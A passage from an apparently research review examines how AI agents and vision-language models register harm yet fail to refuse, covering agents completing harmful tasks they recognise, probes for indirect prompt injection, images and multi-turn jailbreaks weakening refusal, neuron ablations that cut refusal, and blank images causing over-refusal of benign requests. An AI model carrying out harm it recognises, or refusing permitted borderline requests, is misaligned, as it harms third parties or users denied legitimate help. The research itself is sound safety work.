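| On the review page | No | 29 | 88 | 71 |
| On the review page | Yes | 45 | 64 | 37 |
| In an email read earlier | No | 2–3 | 93–94 | 92–94 |
| In an email read earlier | Yes | 9–14 | 81–82 | 77–78 |

When shown all the pages together, the same model with reasoning had output STOP for 94 percent of harmful tasks. Some of the drop is a selection effect, since agents that noticed the danger and stopped earlier never reached the review page. But selection can't easily explain why the answers depend so heavily on where the fact was.

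The model seems to lack the facts from the email when it acts, and the researchers interpret the result similarly. The software around the model may be partly responsible. At each step, the agent receives the current screenshot, the two before it, and a text record of its earlier actions and visible replies, but not older screenshots or its own earlier reasoning. By the time the agent in the ointment run placed the order, the warning it had written to itself was no longer in its input, and the email probably wasn't either.

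The researchers argue that missing context doesn't explain the main effect, because DeepSeek-V4.1 still did harm in 39 to 63 percent of runs when the fact about the person was on the booking form. This only partly rules out missing context, because no page contains both facts. The agent still needed the other fact, such as the temperature of the tub, from an earlier page that may also have dropped out of its context.

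A smaller pilot is better evidence on this point because its tasks had only four steps, so lost context is unlikely to explain the results. It included only cases where the model could tell the harmful version from the benign one when asked. Even with both facts on one screen, DeepSeek with reasoning took the harmful action in 67 percent of runs. The rate fell to 25 percent when the screen stated the conclusion, and to 1 percent when the user's instruction stated it. The fall from 67 to 25 percent suggests that the model often fails to draw a conclusion while acting that it can draw when asked. When it still took the harmful action after the screen stated the conclusion, it was closer to disregarding a known danger.

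Once an agent reaches the judgment at the point of action, it usually sticks to it. With reasoning, agents that answered STOP on the review page went on to confirm the booking in only 14 of 66 cases. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a written BLOCK shifts the action, while pushing on the internal judgment barely changes it.

The failure also occurs with limits unrelated to harm. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced safety limits with budgets and similar limits, such as a maximum tour price. DeepSeek-V4.1 with reasoning broke these limits in 93 percent of runs when they appeared only on screen, compared with 53 percent for the matching safety limits. Agents thus use on-screen facts poorly in general, but somewhat better when the facts concern safety.

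### Judging and executing on a phone

Memory matters much less at the first step of a task, before the agent has visited any other screens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, compared recognition and refusal at that point in phone agents. They used 144 misuse tasks, including harassment, fraud and fake reviews, and 144 benign tasks. The system prompt and screenshot stayed the same, while the user's message asked the agent either to carry out the task or to judge whether it was harmful. The awareness–execution gap is the share of misuse tasks that the model recognises minus the share that it refuses at the first step:

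| Model | Misuse recognised (%) | Benign tasks judged correctly (%) | Misuse refused at first step (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1 | 99.3 | 2.2 | 90.9 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6 | 84.7 | 7.5 | 75.1 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 68.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 58.6 |

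The models' explanations were mostly sound as well. On the misuse tasks each model had recognised, human raters gave Qwen3.5-Plus's explanations an average score of 4.2 out of 5 and GUI-Owl's 3.8. So the models were probably not just reacting to alarming words.

The refusal rates come from a larger set of 1,381 tasks, but the rates on the 144 misuse tasks were within a point of them. Measuring refusal only at the first step matters more, because the first action is often something innocuous like opening an app, and an agent may still refuse later. When agents ran 50 of the tasks on real phones, GPT-5.4 refused 76 percent of them at some point. With that figure, its gap would be about 20 points instead of 59. Seed-2.0-Pro still refused only 20 percent, and GUI-Owl and AutoGLM-Phone refused none.

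Calling a task harmful also doesn't always mean that a model should refuse it. Sun and colleagues define misuse as breaking certain regulations, and their tasks include posts that flaunt wealth or argue against marriage. They also didn't test whether the models refuse the same requests in ordinary chat. The awareness–execution gap therefore doesn't measure whether refusal transfers from chat to agent tasks, and some of these models might comply in any format.

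To look for an internal cause, Sun and colleagues identified "safety neurons" in GUI-Owl and UI-TARS using plain text questions. For each neuron, they computed the difference in mean activation between harmful and benign questions at the decision position. They kept the neurons whose difference was more than three standard deviations above their layer's average, about 4,000 in GUI-Owl. These neurons were much more active when the model judged a misuse task than when it carried out the same task. During execution, their activity moved towards the level for benign tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that later training on phone tasks may have weakened the effects of safety training, in addition to that training's limited carry-over from chat.

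The difference might mean that the harm signal fades when the model acts. It might also come from the judging prompt, which contains the word "harmful" and asks for a safety assessment, and so could activate these neurons whatever the task is. The experiment has no condition in which the model judges a benign task, so it's hard to say how much of the difference reflects recognition of this particular harm.

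Another reason for caution is that the neurons were chosen because they respond to harmful text questions. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm signal comes from partly different neurons in chat and in tool use, so harm could still be readable from other neurons during execution. The selected neurons do affect refusal, since boosting them made both models refuse more than half of the misuse tasks. But the result is better evidence that a chat-based safety signal weakens during execution than that the model no longer represents the harm.

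### Exposure to injected instructions

Another line of work reads activations while the agent is acting to detect indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool result contained such an instruction. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. One model's probe also worked on two other benchmarks and, with a small loss in performance, between English and Chinese. The label records only that planted text is present, whether or not following it would cause harm and whether or not the agent obeys. The probes worked nearly as well on two base models,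 which had not yet had any safety training, so the signal needn't involve a judgment that something is wrong. A language-model judge examined 634 turns from one vulnerable model in which the probe had correctly detected an injection. The model's reasoning ignored the risk in 31 percent of them and recognised it but did not successfully defend against it in 47 percent, while the model responded safely in the other 22 percent.

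Even as a measure of exposure, the probe is less precise than its scores suggest. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated the training procedure on six open models. Position in the conversation and text length alone, without the models' activations, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. In applications covered by the training data, the median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and the standard probe typically raised a false alarm on 80 percent of the clean cases. Adding such clean cases and harmless look-alikes to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.98 and cut those false alarms to 17 percent. The activations therefore carry information about injections, but a probe has to be trained on closely matched cases to isolate it. Tests on new attacks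 or new languages can't reveal the problem if position and length also predict the injections there.

The same problem arises with screenshots. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a model that reads web pages as images. The probe detected malicious banners almost perfectly, but it couldn't reliably tell them apart from the same banners with the text replaced by gibberish of the same length. The comparison used only 20 test pairs, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

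## Harmful images: what registers and what triggers refusal

Agents that work from screenshots and chatbots that accept photos use vision-language models, most of which combine a vision encoder with a language model. The encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each one. A component called the projector then converts these vectors into image tokens, in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes image and text tokens as a single sequence, through the same layers. Its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests mainly on text-only examples. If someone sends a photo of a bomb and asks "How do I make this?", that training helps only if the photo affects the later layers in much the same way as the word "bomb" would.

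### An early finding: images seem safer

One of the first studies to look inside vision-language models, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), suggested that harm in images hardly registers. Zou, Kang and colleagues examined two early models, LLaVA 1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. They paired each image request with a text version that replaced the image with a caption, then trained linear probes to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90 percent of the time on text but only about 65 percent on images, where guessing would give about 50.

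The text probe labelled 95 percent of safe image requests and 70 percent of unsafe ones as safe. Probes trained on images also did badly, so a wrong threshold can't fully explain these errors, even though they resemble those of probes in earlier sections that ranked cases well but had the wrong threshold.

Images also moved the activations towards "safe" for harmful requests that the model answered. Let $\hat s$ be the direction from unsafe to safe text requests. The average shift from the caption version to the image version had a cosine similarity with $\hat s$ above 0.7 for these requests and below 0.2 for harmful image requests that the model refused. Even a blank image shifted the activations somewhat towards "safe".

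Zou and colleagues' correction, called ShiftDC, removes this part of the shift and leaves the rest of the image's effect alone:

$$x' = x_{\text{image}} - \big[(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}})\cdot \hat s\,\big]\,\hat s$$

Afterwards the image request has the same score along $\hat s$ as its caption version. Gupta and colleagues later did much the same when they patched chat scores into tool tasks. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, ShiftDC reduced harmful answers from 69 to 40 percent when the image contained harmful words, and from 45 to 38 percent when it was a generated picture. It had almost no effect on general image tasks. The model gave harmful answers to 49 percent of the plain-text requests, so written words inside images weakened its refusal, but generated pictures did not.

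Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object to how this research moves the harm in a request into the image. Researchers rewrite "how to hack into personal devices" as "how to perform this activity" and add a picture, but a picture can't easily show fraud or a breach of privacy the way it can show a bomb. A probe may then fail because the input doesn't contain the harm, rather than because the model failed to recognize it.

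Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful text and added an image. In the middle and later layers of three older models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B, probes almost perfectly separated benign requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. Yet adding even a blank image to harmful text raised LLaVA's rate of harmful answers by 28 percentage points on one benchmark. An image can weaken refusal even when probes can still detect the harm in the text. The earlier finding could still hold, because a model might register harm that it reads in the text but miss harm that appears only in a picture.

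### More recent models notice more, but unevenly

The evidence on later models is mixed. In *Contextual Image Attack* (2025), the activations of InternVL2.5 78B clearly separated harmful from benign requests when the requests were text, but barely did so when the harm was part of a pictured scene. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, report nearly the opposite for a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B with extra safety training. Harm that arose only from the combination of image and text could be detected almost perfectly in the model's activations, although the directions that revealed it didn't control refusal.

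*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open video models on 5,020 videos. When asked, the models labelled the videos' main attributes with 81 to 96 percent accuracy. But when a harmful video came with a harmless-sounding question, they refused 14 percent of the time and gave harmful answers 48 percent of the time, compared with 53 and 36 percent when the question itself was openly harmful.

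The researchers also scored these inputs along a refusal direction. In all six models, a harmful video with a benign question scored lower than a harmful question without a video. In four, the video and benign question together scored higher than the benign question alone, which the researchers take as a sign that the harm in the video isn't completely ignored. But the experiment had no harmless videos, so the score might have risen with any video. The benign question alone is also an odd baseline. Qwen2-VL 7B refused 91 percent of these questions without the video, presumably because they asked about something it couldn't see. Missing tools caused a similar problem in the AgentHarm comparison.

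*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which Qwen3-VL 8B responded safely to 98 percent of requests when the harm was in the text and 53 percent when it was in the image. The researchers then examined 200 of the model's unsafe replies to image requests. In 37 percent, the model seemed not to have noticed the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63 percent, it responded to the risky content but didn't treat it as a danger. For example, when a user asked for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item", the model replied that the item was a firearm and then gave the tips.

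A model may register an object without mentioning it, so the model probably missed the object in at most 37 percent of these cases. The replies show that it often identifies what is in the picture, but it can name a firearm without recognising that a request about it is harmful.

Xiao and colleagues also retested ShiftDC on four models more recent than LLaVA 1.5. It reduced harmful answers to instructions written inside images from 32 to 20 percent in Gemma 3 12B, but raised them from 43 to 54 percent in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. ShiftDC can help only if the image makes a request look safer to the model than the image's caption does, and if the model's refusals depend on the activation direction along which the request looks safer. At least one of these conditions seems not to hold in some later models.

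### Ten models and three kinds of text

The most systematic comparison of harm in text and in images is *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Developers built six of them by adding vision to a finished language model. The other four are "natively multimodal", which usually means training on images and text together.

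The researchers took 472 harmful requests that models reliably refuse in text and combined three kinds of text with eight image conditions. The text was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction stating that the image shows an activity and asking for the steps to perform it. The image conditions included no image, a blank, a harmless photo, a harmful picture, and harmful words rendered as an image. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused in five of the combinations:

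| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
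| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Most models refused harmful text whatever the image was. The clearest exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL 7B and GLM-4.1V, which refused less often when the image was harmful, and Qwen3-VL 2B, which refused more often with any image, even a blank one.

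Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, partly because the models seldom refused a harmless question paired with a harmful picture. This is weak evidence that the models fail to register the picture's harm, because the question had nothing to do with the picture and answering it was the right response. The models refused 1 to 6 percent of these questions without an image and 4 to 42 percent with the harmful picture, so the picture had some effect, though a harmless one might have too.

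The neutral instruction is a better test because only the image makes the request harmful. Four models refused it about 90 percent of the time when the picture was harmful, so a picture can trigger refusal in those models without harmful text. GLM-4.1V refused only 10 percent of the time. Much of the variation is therefore between models, and the general claim that images bypass refusal no longer fits the other four.

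All ten models refused harmful words inside an image more often than harmful pictures. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much text the model can read from the image. Another possible reason, which Wei and colleagues raised, is that a generated picture often doesn't convey the whole request, while rendered words do. LLaVA 1.5 showed the reverse pattern, giving more harmful answers when words appeared in the image. In later models, words read from images seem to trigger the same refusal behaviour as ordinary text.

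### The search for safety neurons

To find what causes these refusals, Li and colleagues searched each model for "safety neurons", whose activity makes the model refuse. They counted each number computed inside a layer's main components as a neuron, which gives about a million candidates per model.

They first compared harmful requests that the model refused with safe requests that it answered. For each neuron, they measured how much its activity at the decision position differed between the two groups, and kept the 1,800 to 2,300 neurons that stood out most from others in their layer. They then tested candidates one at a time by replacing the neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and measuring how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with a typical refusal, such as "I cannot". They counted a neuron as confirmed only if its effect clearly exceeded those of 300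 control neurons, after correcting for the large number of tests.

When a researcher silences one neuron, others can take over, so a single search misses these backups. The researchers therefore silenced all the confirmed neurons and repeated the search, for up to three rounds. The first round found only 38 to 78 percent of the neurons they eventually confirmed.

They ran the search once with 1,800 text requests and once with 4,834 images, half of them harmful, each paired with the neutral instruction. They confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model with text, 88 on average, but between 0 and 9 with images, even though the image search covered one more component in each layer.

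Silencing the text neurons reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on similar text requests and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset. Silencing the visual neurons reduced refusals on similar images by a median of 17 points, and silencing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL 7B reduced them by 40 points. But on new images the effect nearly vanished, and it was zero for that neuron. Li and colleagues suspect that the visual neurons respond to surface features of the images used to find them. More than 80 percent of the harmful images in that set came from one collection of real photos, while the new ones came from an existing benchmark or an image generator, so the change in style may have been enough to eliminate most of the effect.

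The text neurons also affect refusals of harmful images. Silencing them reduced refusals by 43 points on average when the text was harmful, and by 20 points when the instruction was neutral and only the picture was harmful. In Qwen3.5 9B, the reduction was larger for harmful pictures (33 points) than for harmful text (8 points). Silencing the visual neurons changed refusals of harmful text by about a point, and its effect on refusals of harmful pictures ranged from a 7-point fall to a 24-point rise.

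The name "text neurons" is therefore slightly misleading. The researchers found these neurons using text, but harm in pictures evidently also triggers refusal partly through them. This is good evidence that text and images share a path to refusal. It also suggests that the failures on images arise at least partly at the earlier step where the harm in a picture should activate that path.

The search selects neurons by their effect on the first word of a refusal, so it may miss neurons involved in a reply that describes the picture before declining. Some of the neurons it finds may also control only the wording of a refusal. In some models, silencing the text neurons removed stock refusal phrases much more often than it removed refusals as judged by GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues accepted a similar point about their refusal direction in text chat.

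### Why "diffuse" does not mean "absent"

Finding no visual neurons doesn't show that a model has no safety response to images. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90 percent of the harmful images in the search, yet the search confirmed no visual neurons in it. Something in the model must produce those refusals. (The zero for GLM-4.1V means less, because that model refused only about 6 percent of the images and there was little to explain.)

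This is because the search tests neurons individually. Suppose that 50 neurons each add 1 percentage point to the refusal rate, and that silencing a control neuron typically changes it by 0.1 points. The search finds all 50, because each effect is much larger than the noise. If 2,000 neurons each add 0.025 points instead, the total is still 50 points, but the search finds none of them because each effect is smaller than the noise. Li and colleagues call a response "diffuse" when it isn't concentrated in a few neurons.

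They then looked for directions in activation space, which can combine many neurons. At one layer for each format, they found the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, and ablated increasing numbers of them at once. For text, the effect on refusals levelled off after about 5 directions. For images, it kept growing until at least 50. The detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, as changes in the refusal rate in percentage points, are less clear-cut than that summary suggests:

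| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect on text levels off early and is very small. Removing five directions cut refusals by only 5 points, so most of what makes the model refuse text lies outside these directions. Arditi and colleagues removed far more refusal with a single direction, but they ablated it at every layer.

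For images, removing a single direction lowered refusal by 30 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. But removing 50 random directions also had a much larger effect than removing one random direction. After subtracting the random effect, one direction accounts for 25 points and 50 directions for 28, so the evidence that visual safety needs 50 or more directions is fairly weak, at least in this model. Across the four models that refused enough images to measure it, the raw effect grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions.

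The same table is fairly strong evidence that the model has some internal signal of harm in images that affects refusal. Removing directions that separate harmful from safe images stops the model from refusing many harmful images, and removing random directions does this much less. The neuron search, however, didn't link this signal to particular neurons.

### Switching on refusal directions from text

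If a model recognizes harm in an image but this activates refusal too weakly, strengthening the refusal signal should make the model refuse harmful images more often without affecting how it responds to harmless ones. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tried this with a direction computed entirely from text, by contrasting malicious instructions the model refused with ordinary ones it answered.

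Their first attempts made models refuse many harmless images. In the models they examined, both safe and unsafe images tended to lie towards the refusal side, most strongly in Gemma 3 4B. This common component obscured the difference between safe and unsafe images. The researchers estimated it by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no content, and then subtracted that average $\mu$ from each new activation.

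Suppose plain coloured images score 6 on the refusal direction, a holiday photo scores 5 and a violent photo scores 8. All three scores are positive, so a rule that strengthens any positive score would push the model towards refusing the holiday photo too. Subtracting the plain-image score of 6 leaves the holiday photo at −1 and the violent photo at 2, so the rule affects only the violent photo.

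The resulting method is called MARS. At a layer chosen using text data, it amounts to the following rule:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \rho\,\hat r & \text{if } (x-\mu)\cdot\hat r > 0\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the text refusal direction, and the step size $\rho$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused and one for answered text requests. The researchers tested MARS by asking five models to describe safe and unsafe images. They also gave them MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with images, to check for lost ability. All figures are percentages, before and after MARS:

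| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |

Refusals rose by 25 to 68 points on unsafe images and by up to 10 points on safe ones. Without centring, Molmo2 refused 99 percent of safe images. Refusal rates on safe photos don't capture every side effect, however. Qwen3.5 9B refused hardly any of these photos but lost almost 13 points on MMMU, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal. Some of the added refusals of unsafe images may also be unnecessary, because describing such an image isn't always harmful.

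MARS also raised the refusal rate for harmful videos paired with benign questions from 29 to 88 percent in Qwen3-VL 8B, but only from 5 to 12 percent in InternVL3.5 8B.

Xiao and colleagues developed a similar method, SRT, but used image data as well. They took the model's average activation on harmful text requests it had refused and subtracted its average activation on harmful image requests it had answered. Adding this direction made models more likely to refuse almost any image request. But at certain layers, just before those that most strongly drive refusal, it affected risky requests much more than harmless ones. The researchers then adjusted the direction from one of those layers, using 300 harmful and 217 harmless examples, so that it disturbed harmless requests less.

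In Qwen3-VL 8B, SRT reduced unsafe answers from 47 to 20 percent on SIUO, a benchmark where the image and text are harmless separately but dangerous together. The unadjusted direction alone reduced them to 25 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the later adjustment. On instructions written inside images, SRT reduced unsafe answers from 29 to 8 percent. On another set, which pairs unsafe images with harmless text, it reduced harmful answers only from 92 to 64 percent.

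Over-refusal is harder to judge for SRT because the evidence is mainly scores on general image benchmarks. These hardly changed, but one of the three, MM-Vet, also supplied all 217 harmless training examples, so its score isn't an independent check. A better sign is that the share of Qwen3-VL 8B's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38 to 70 percent, which more refusals alone couldn't have achieved.

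### What the transfer implies

Both results suggest that the model registers harm in images and is able to refuse, but that the signal is normally too weak to trigger refusal. MARS pushes an image's activation towards refusal only if it already lies on the refusal side of a neutral image's activation. A direction learned from text can therefore detect harm in images often enough to be useful. The refusals that follow show that later layers also respond to this direction when the input is an image.

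MARS, though, uses an outside rule to check which side of a boundary an activation lies on and then apply the push, so it doesn't show that the model's own later layers distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones. SRT is more informative because it adds the same vector to every input. If that makes the model refuse risky requests much more often than harmless ones, the inputs must already differ in a way that affects later computation. Risky requests may start out closer to refusal, or the added vector may make the model respond more to danger in the image. Xiao and colleagues found that the vector increased attention to image tokens that represent harmful things, which slightly favours the second explanation.

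A missing representation is therefore unlikely to explain the cases that these methods correct. It could still explain the others, such as most of the videos in InternVL3.5 and the 64 percent of unsafe images that still got harmful answers.

Having a model put the harm into words can also trigger refusal. *V-DEAL* tested a prompt that instructed models to summarise what they saw in a harmful video and consider it before deciding whether to answer. The share of harmful answers fell from 48 percent to less than 1 percent on average. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that a written BLOCK changes the action. But the main tests of the prompt used only harmful videos, so they don't show whether it also makes models refuse harmless ones.

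### A blank image can make models refuse more

So far, most of the evidence concerns images that weaken refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that an image with no content at all can have the opposite effect. They sent models the same text requests with and without a blank white canvas. Some requests were clearly neutral, and others were borderline, meaning that they sounded harmful but were benign, such as questions about privacy or self-harm. The table also includes a set of truly harmful requests, all in percent, without and with the canvas:

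| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline benign requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Refusals of borderline benign requests rose by 23 to 51 points in three of the four models. Neutral requests were mostly unaffected, as expected if the threshold for refusal fell, because they are too far below it for the change to make much difference.

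Signal detection theory allows a rough check if we count every harmful request that got no harmful answer as a refusal. It measures how well a model tells harmful requests from benign ones ($d'$) and how strongly it leans towards answering or refusing ($c$, where lower values mean a stronger lean towards refusing). With the canvas, $d'$ falls from about 2.7 to 2.4 for GPT-4o mini, and $c$ falls from −0.2 to −1.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, $d'$ falls from 2.5 to 2.1 and $c$ from 0 to −0.6. The canvas thus makes both models much more likely to refuse and slightly worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. The exact values are uncertain because each set has only 100 requests.

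Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a blank black canvas attached than with a white one of the same size. Extra caution around images might be reasonable if people attach them to risky requests more often, but that wouldn't justify treating the two colours differently. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals that came with attaching one.

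The open model Qwen3-VL 8B showed the effect too. In three runs, the canvas raised its refusals of borderline requests by 28 to 32 percentage points from a baseline of just over 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues ran this model themselves with no moderation software around it, so a hidden filter can't be the cause. Input length can't be the cause either, because adding the same number of tokens of irrelevant text didn't raise refusals.

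The direction of the effect varies between models. The canvas had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-VL 7B or InternVL3 8B. It raised the share of harmful requests that Pixtral 12B answered harmfully from 48 to 81 percent, and it also made LLaVA 1.5 7B refuse less, as Wei and colleagues had found. Zou and colleagues' conclusion that images shift models towards "safe" may therefore be right for the models they studied, but it doesn't hold for vision-language models in general. Zhang and colleagues measured only replies, so their experiment can't show whether the canvas changes the internal harm signal or what the model does with it.

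Comparing a harmful image with no image mixes the effect of the harm with the effect of having any image, which can be just as large. Experiments therefore need a harmless or blank image as a control. Li and colleagues found that adding a harmful picture to a harmless question raised Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal rate from 2 to 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues' data provide a rough control, since a blank canvas raised the same model's refusals of neutral requests by only about 3 points. The two studies used different questions, but most of the 23-point increase probably came from what the picture showed.

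## Multi-turn conversations: harm that builds up over several messages

In the experiments so far, researchers could locate the harm in a request, a policy or a picture. This is harder when a conversation reaches a harmful goal in steps, like the one about the neighbour's medical records that ends with a request for a phone script. The harm can be in the latest message, in the earlier messages, or only in the combination.

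Four measurements would separate these possibilities. Let $s(h, m)$ be the harm score at the end of message $m$ after history $h$. A subscript 1 marks the version from the harmful conversation, and 0 marks a harmless substitute. The part of the signal that comes from the combination is

$$I = \big[s(h_1, m_1) - s(h_0, m_1)\big] - \big[s(h_1, m_0) - s(h_0, m_0)\big].$$

Suppose the script request scores 3 after the questions about records offices and 0.5 after a chat about gardening, while a request for a soup recipe scores 0.5 after the same questions and 0 after the same chat. Then $I$ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, so most of the script request's score comes from combining it with the questions about records offices. None of the experiments below measures all four scores.

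Researchers who work only with the text also disagree about where the harm is. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, look for the earliest turn at which the model's next reply would make the whole conversation sufficient to enable harm. On that definition, the harm depends on the reply as well as what the user wrote. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, instead replace single messages or passages with neutral text and rerun the conversation to see whether the outcome becomes safer. In 579 of their 1,217 harmful conversations, no single passage made enough difference to count. We would expect this if the harm is spread out, but some of these conversations may contain little harm. When two people checked 86 of them, both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in only 42 percent.

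### Four views of the same conversation

Husieva and Alvarez studied how readable harm is inside the model as a conversation goes on. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and generated conversations with three published methods: Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. In each, GPT-4o played a user working towards a harmful goal by steps, with 20 attempts per goal and at most ten turns per attempt. The researchers then gave the model four different views of the material:

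- The full view has every message and reply up to the current turn.
- The no-history view has only the current message.
- The neutral view has the original goal, stated openly, after several harmless filler turns.
- The compressed view has the whole conversation pasted into a single user message.

They read activations at eight layers and at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues had used for single messages, the last token of the message and the marker that closes it. From these they computed four difference-in-means directions:

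| Direction | What it contrasts | Where they read it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message harm | Harmful and benign goals, each sent alone | Last token of the message |
| Depth-matched harm | The same goals after harmless filler turns | Last token of the message |
| Conversation harm | Final messages of conversations with harmful and benign goals | Last token of the message |
| Outcome | Final turns of harmful conversations that succeeded and that failed | Closing marker |

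The researchers used 100 pairs of harmful and benign goals on matching topics to build the harm directions. For testing, they took 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset, choosing harmful goals that differed from those in the first set.

Harm was easier to read in middle and late turns than in early ones. This difference was clearest for the conversation harm direction, and for conversations generated with Crescendo and ActorAttack. Using the full conversation gave the highest AUROC across models and conversation sets, while removing or compressing the history generally lowered it. The signal was strongest in the middle and late layers. The paper shows these AUROCs as bar charts of the median across layers and gives no table of values.

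A harm direction from one set of conversations worked moderately well on the other sets, but usually worked best on its own. Directions from different sets had low to moderate cosine similarity, and those from X-Teaming differed most from the rest. Directions with low cosine similarity can still rank requests similarly, as the chat and tool directions did on AgentHarm. But the conversations in all three sets had the same goals, so directions that captured only the harm in those goals should have been much the same. Each direction probably also captures how conversations from one method are written.

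The harm directions were only weakly aligned with the outcome direction. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that harm becomes more readable in the model's representations as these conversations proceed, and that the conversations therefore don't work by suppressing it. They attribute success to something partly separate that relates to refusal.

### Are later messages just more explicit?

Some of the rise in AUROC follows from the design, because the researchers built the conversation harm direction from final messages, which late messages resemble more than early ones do. This can't be the whole explanation, since AUROC generally rose for the single-message direction as well. But that direction comes from openly harmful requests, so it would respond more strongly to later messages if they stated the goal more openly, a possibility Husieva and Alvarez mention. The main result would then be much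 less surprising, because the model would only be registering harm once the text contained it.

The no-history view partly tests this. Removing everything before the latest message generally lowered the AUROC, but it should have made little difference if all the harm were in that message, so the history seems to contribute something. However, the history also includes the model's earlier replies, which may already contain harmful material if the model has been complying. The signal at the latest message could then partly reflect what the model has already written, rather than what the user is building up to.

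The full view may also have had an advantage, because the conversation direction appears to come from complete conversations and the other views test it on inputs unlike those it was built on. A fairer comparison would build a separate direction for each view and test it on that view. The neutral view uses the openly stated goal instead of the last message of the actual conversation, so there is no measurement of that last message after a harmless history, which is $s(h_0, m_1)$ in the formula above.

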